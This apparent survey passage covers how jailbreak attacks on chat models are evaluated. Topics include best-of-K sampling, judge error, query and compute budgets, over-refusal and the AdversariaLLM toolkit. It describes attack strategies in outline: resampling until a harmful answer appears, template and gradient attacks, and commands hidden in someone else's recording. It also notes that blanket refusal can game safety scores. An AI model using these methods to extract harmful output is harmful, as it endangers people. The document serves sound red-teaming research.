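Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal once and a harmful response the next time. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among K is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison used the best of 392 answers for its proposed method but a single answer for a rival method. The reported success rates of 89% and 31% therefore don't show which method was better.

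The number of answers can also reverse the ranking of models. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran one attack on two open models and counted a success if any answer was harmful:

| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |

Gemma looks safer when a tester draws one answer and less safe when the tester draws 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severely harmful answers. Drawing many answers exposes them, much as a worst-case score exposes rare failures that an average hides. Drawing 50 answers is the better test when an attacker can keep trying, as attackers usually can with a chat service.

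The judge is also more likely to make a mistake when it checks more answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Counting the attacker's effort

He et al. compared attacks that were given the same number of queries to the tested model. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack guided by a second language model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for an attack that tries random variations. With 100 queries, the random attack succeeded more often, on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5%. Plotting success rate against the number of queries shows this reversal, which a table for a single query budget cannot show.

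Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead of queries, because queries can differ greatly in how much computation they require. They estimate two operations per model parameter for each token processed, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4.8 trillion operations for 300 tokens. Their main measure is the average computation an attack needs before it succeeds on half the requests.

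They compared three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with up to ten queries per request. An attack based on fixed templates had a success rate of 99% on the smallest model and 94% on the largest, but needed 2.8 times as much computation to reach 50% on the largest. An attack that uses gradients needed 20 times as much. Most of that 20-fold difference may reflect model size, since the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest and each query takes more computation. Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing computation by the number of parameters when they compare models.

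He et al. count queries, which a tester can always observe, and separately record how often the attack calls its own language model. Raw computation is a better measure of how much work an attack takes, and computation per parameter is a fairer measure of how well a model resists, but neither is available for a closed model of unknown size.

### Whether the model is still useful

A chat model can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, just as a detector can block every attack by rejecting every input. Yet only three of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed measured usefulness.

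For a classifier, accuracy on unaltered inputs measures how useful the model is. Chat models have no single equivalent measure because people use them for so many tasks. Testers can at least measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, using the same settings as in the attacks. Otherwise, a model might get its safety score under one system prompt and its usefulness score under a more permissive one.

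### AdversariaLLM and JudgeZoo

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolkit meant to standardise these choices. It contains 12 attacks and a baseline that sends each request unaltered. Three of its six datasets contain harmful requests, two contain harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and one is for studying how refusal works inside a model. A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier work and warns the tester when the settings differ from the original ones.

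The toolkit records the queries, time and arithmetic operations used to find an attack separately from those used to sample answers from the model. It can evaluate several answers at each step of an attack, so a tester can calculate the success rate for many budgets from one run.

The effects measured so far come from correcting software errors, not from changing the judge or the number of answers. Some attacks choose tokens directly, but a user can send only text, which the model may split into different tokens. An attack can therefore find a token sequence that no user could send. Earlier software checked only the attacker's added text, while *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of one attack, the new check rejected 56.4% of candidates and the old one 54.7%, and the new check affected 94% of the runs.

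This and other corrections to how the software handles tokens raised the attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, requests and model weights. Processing several prompts at once also changed the models' answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard software reproduced the answer from a single-prompt run 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the new version. Two teams could therefore report different scores even if they used the same attack and judge.

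*AdversariaLLM* is closer to TextAttack than to AutoAttack. It makes the tester's choices visible and repeatable, but the tester still has to choose the attacks, the judge and the budget. It works mainly with open models and doesn't directly support defences outside the model, such as a separate filter.

### Spoken requests

A tester can use the same judges for a chat model that accepts speech, transcribing the model's reply first if it is spoken. The limit on the input depends on the attacker. Someone speaking to the model directly can say anything, so the threat model sets no limit, as with typed text. Someone who hides a command in another person's recording has to keep the change unnoticed, so a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio or a masking threshold applies again.

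The tester should also send each request as text and check that the model understood the spoken version. Otherwise a model that misheard a harmful request would get credit for refusing it.
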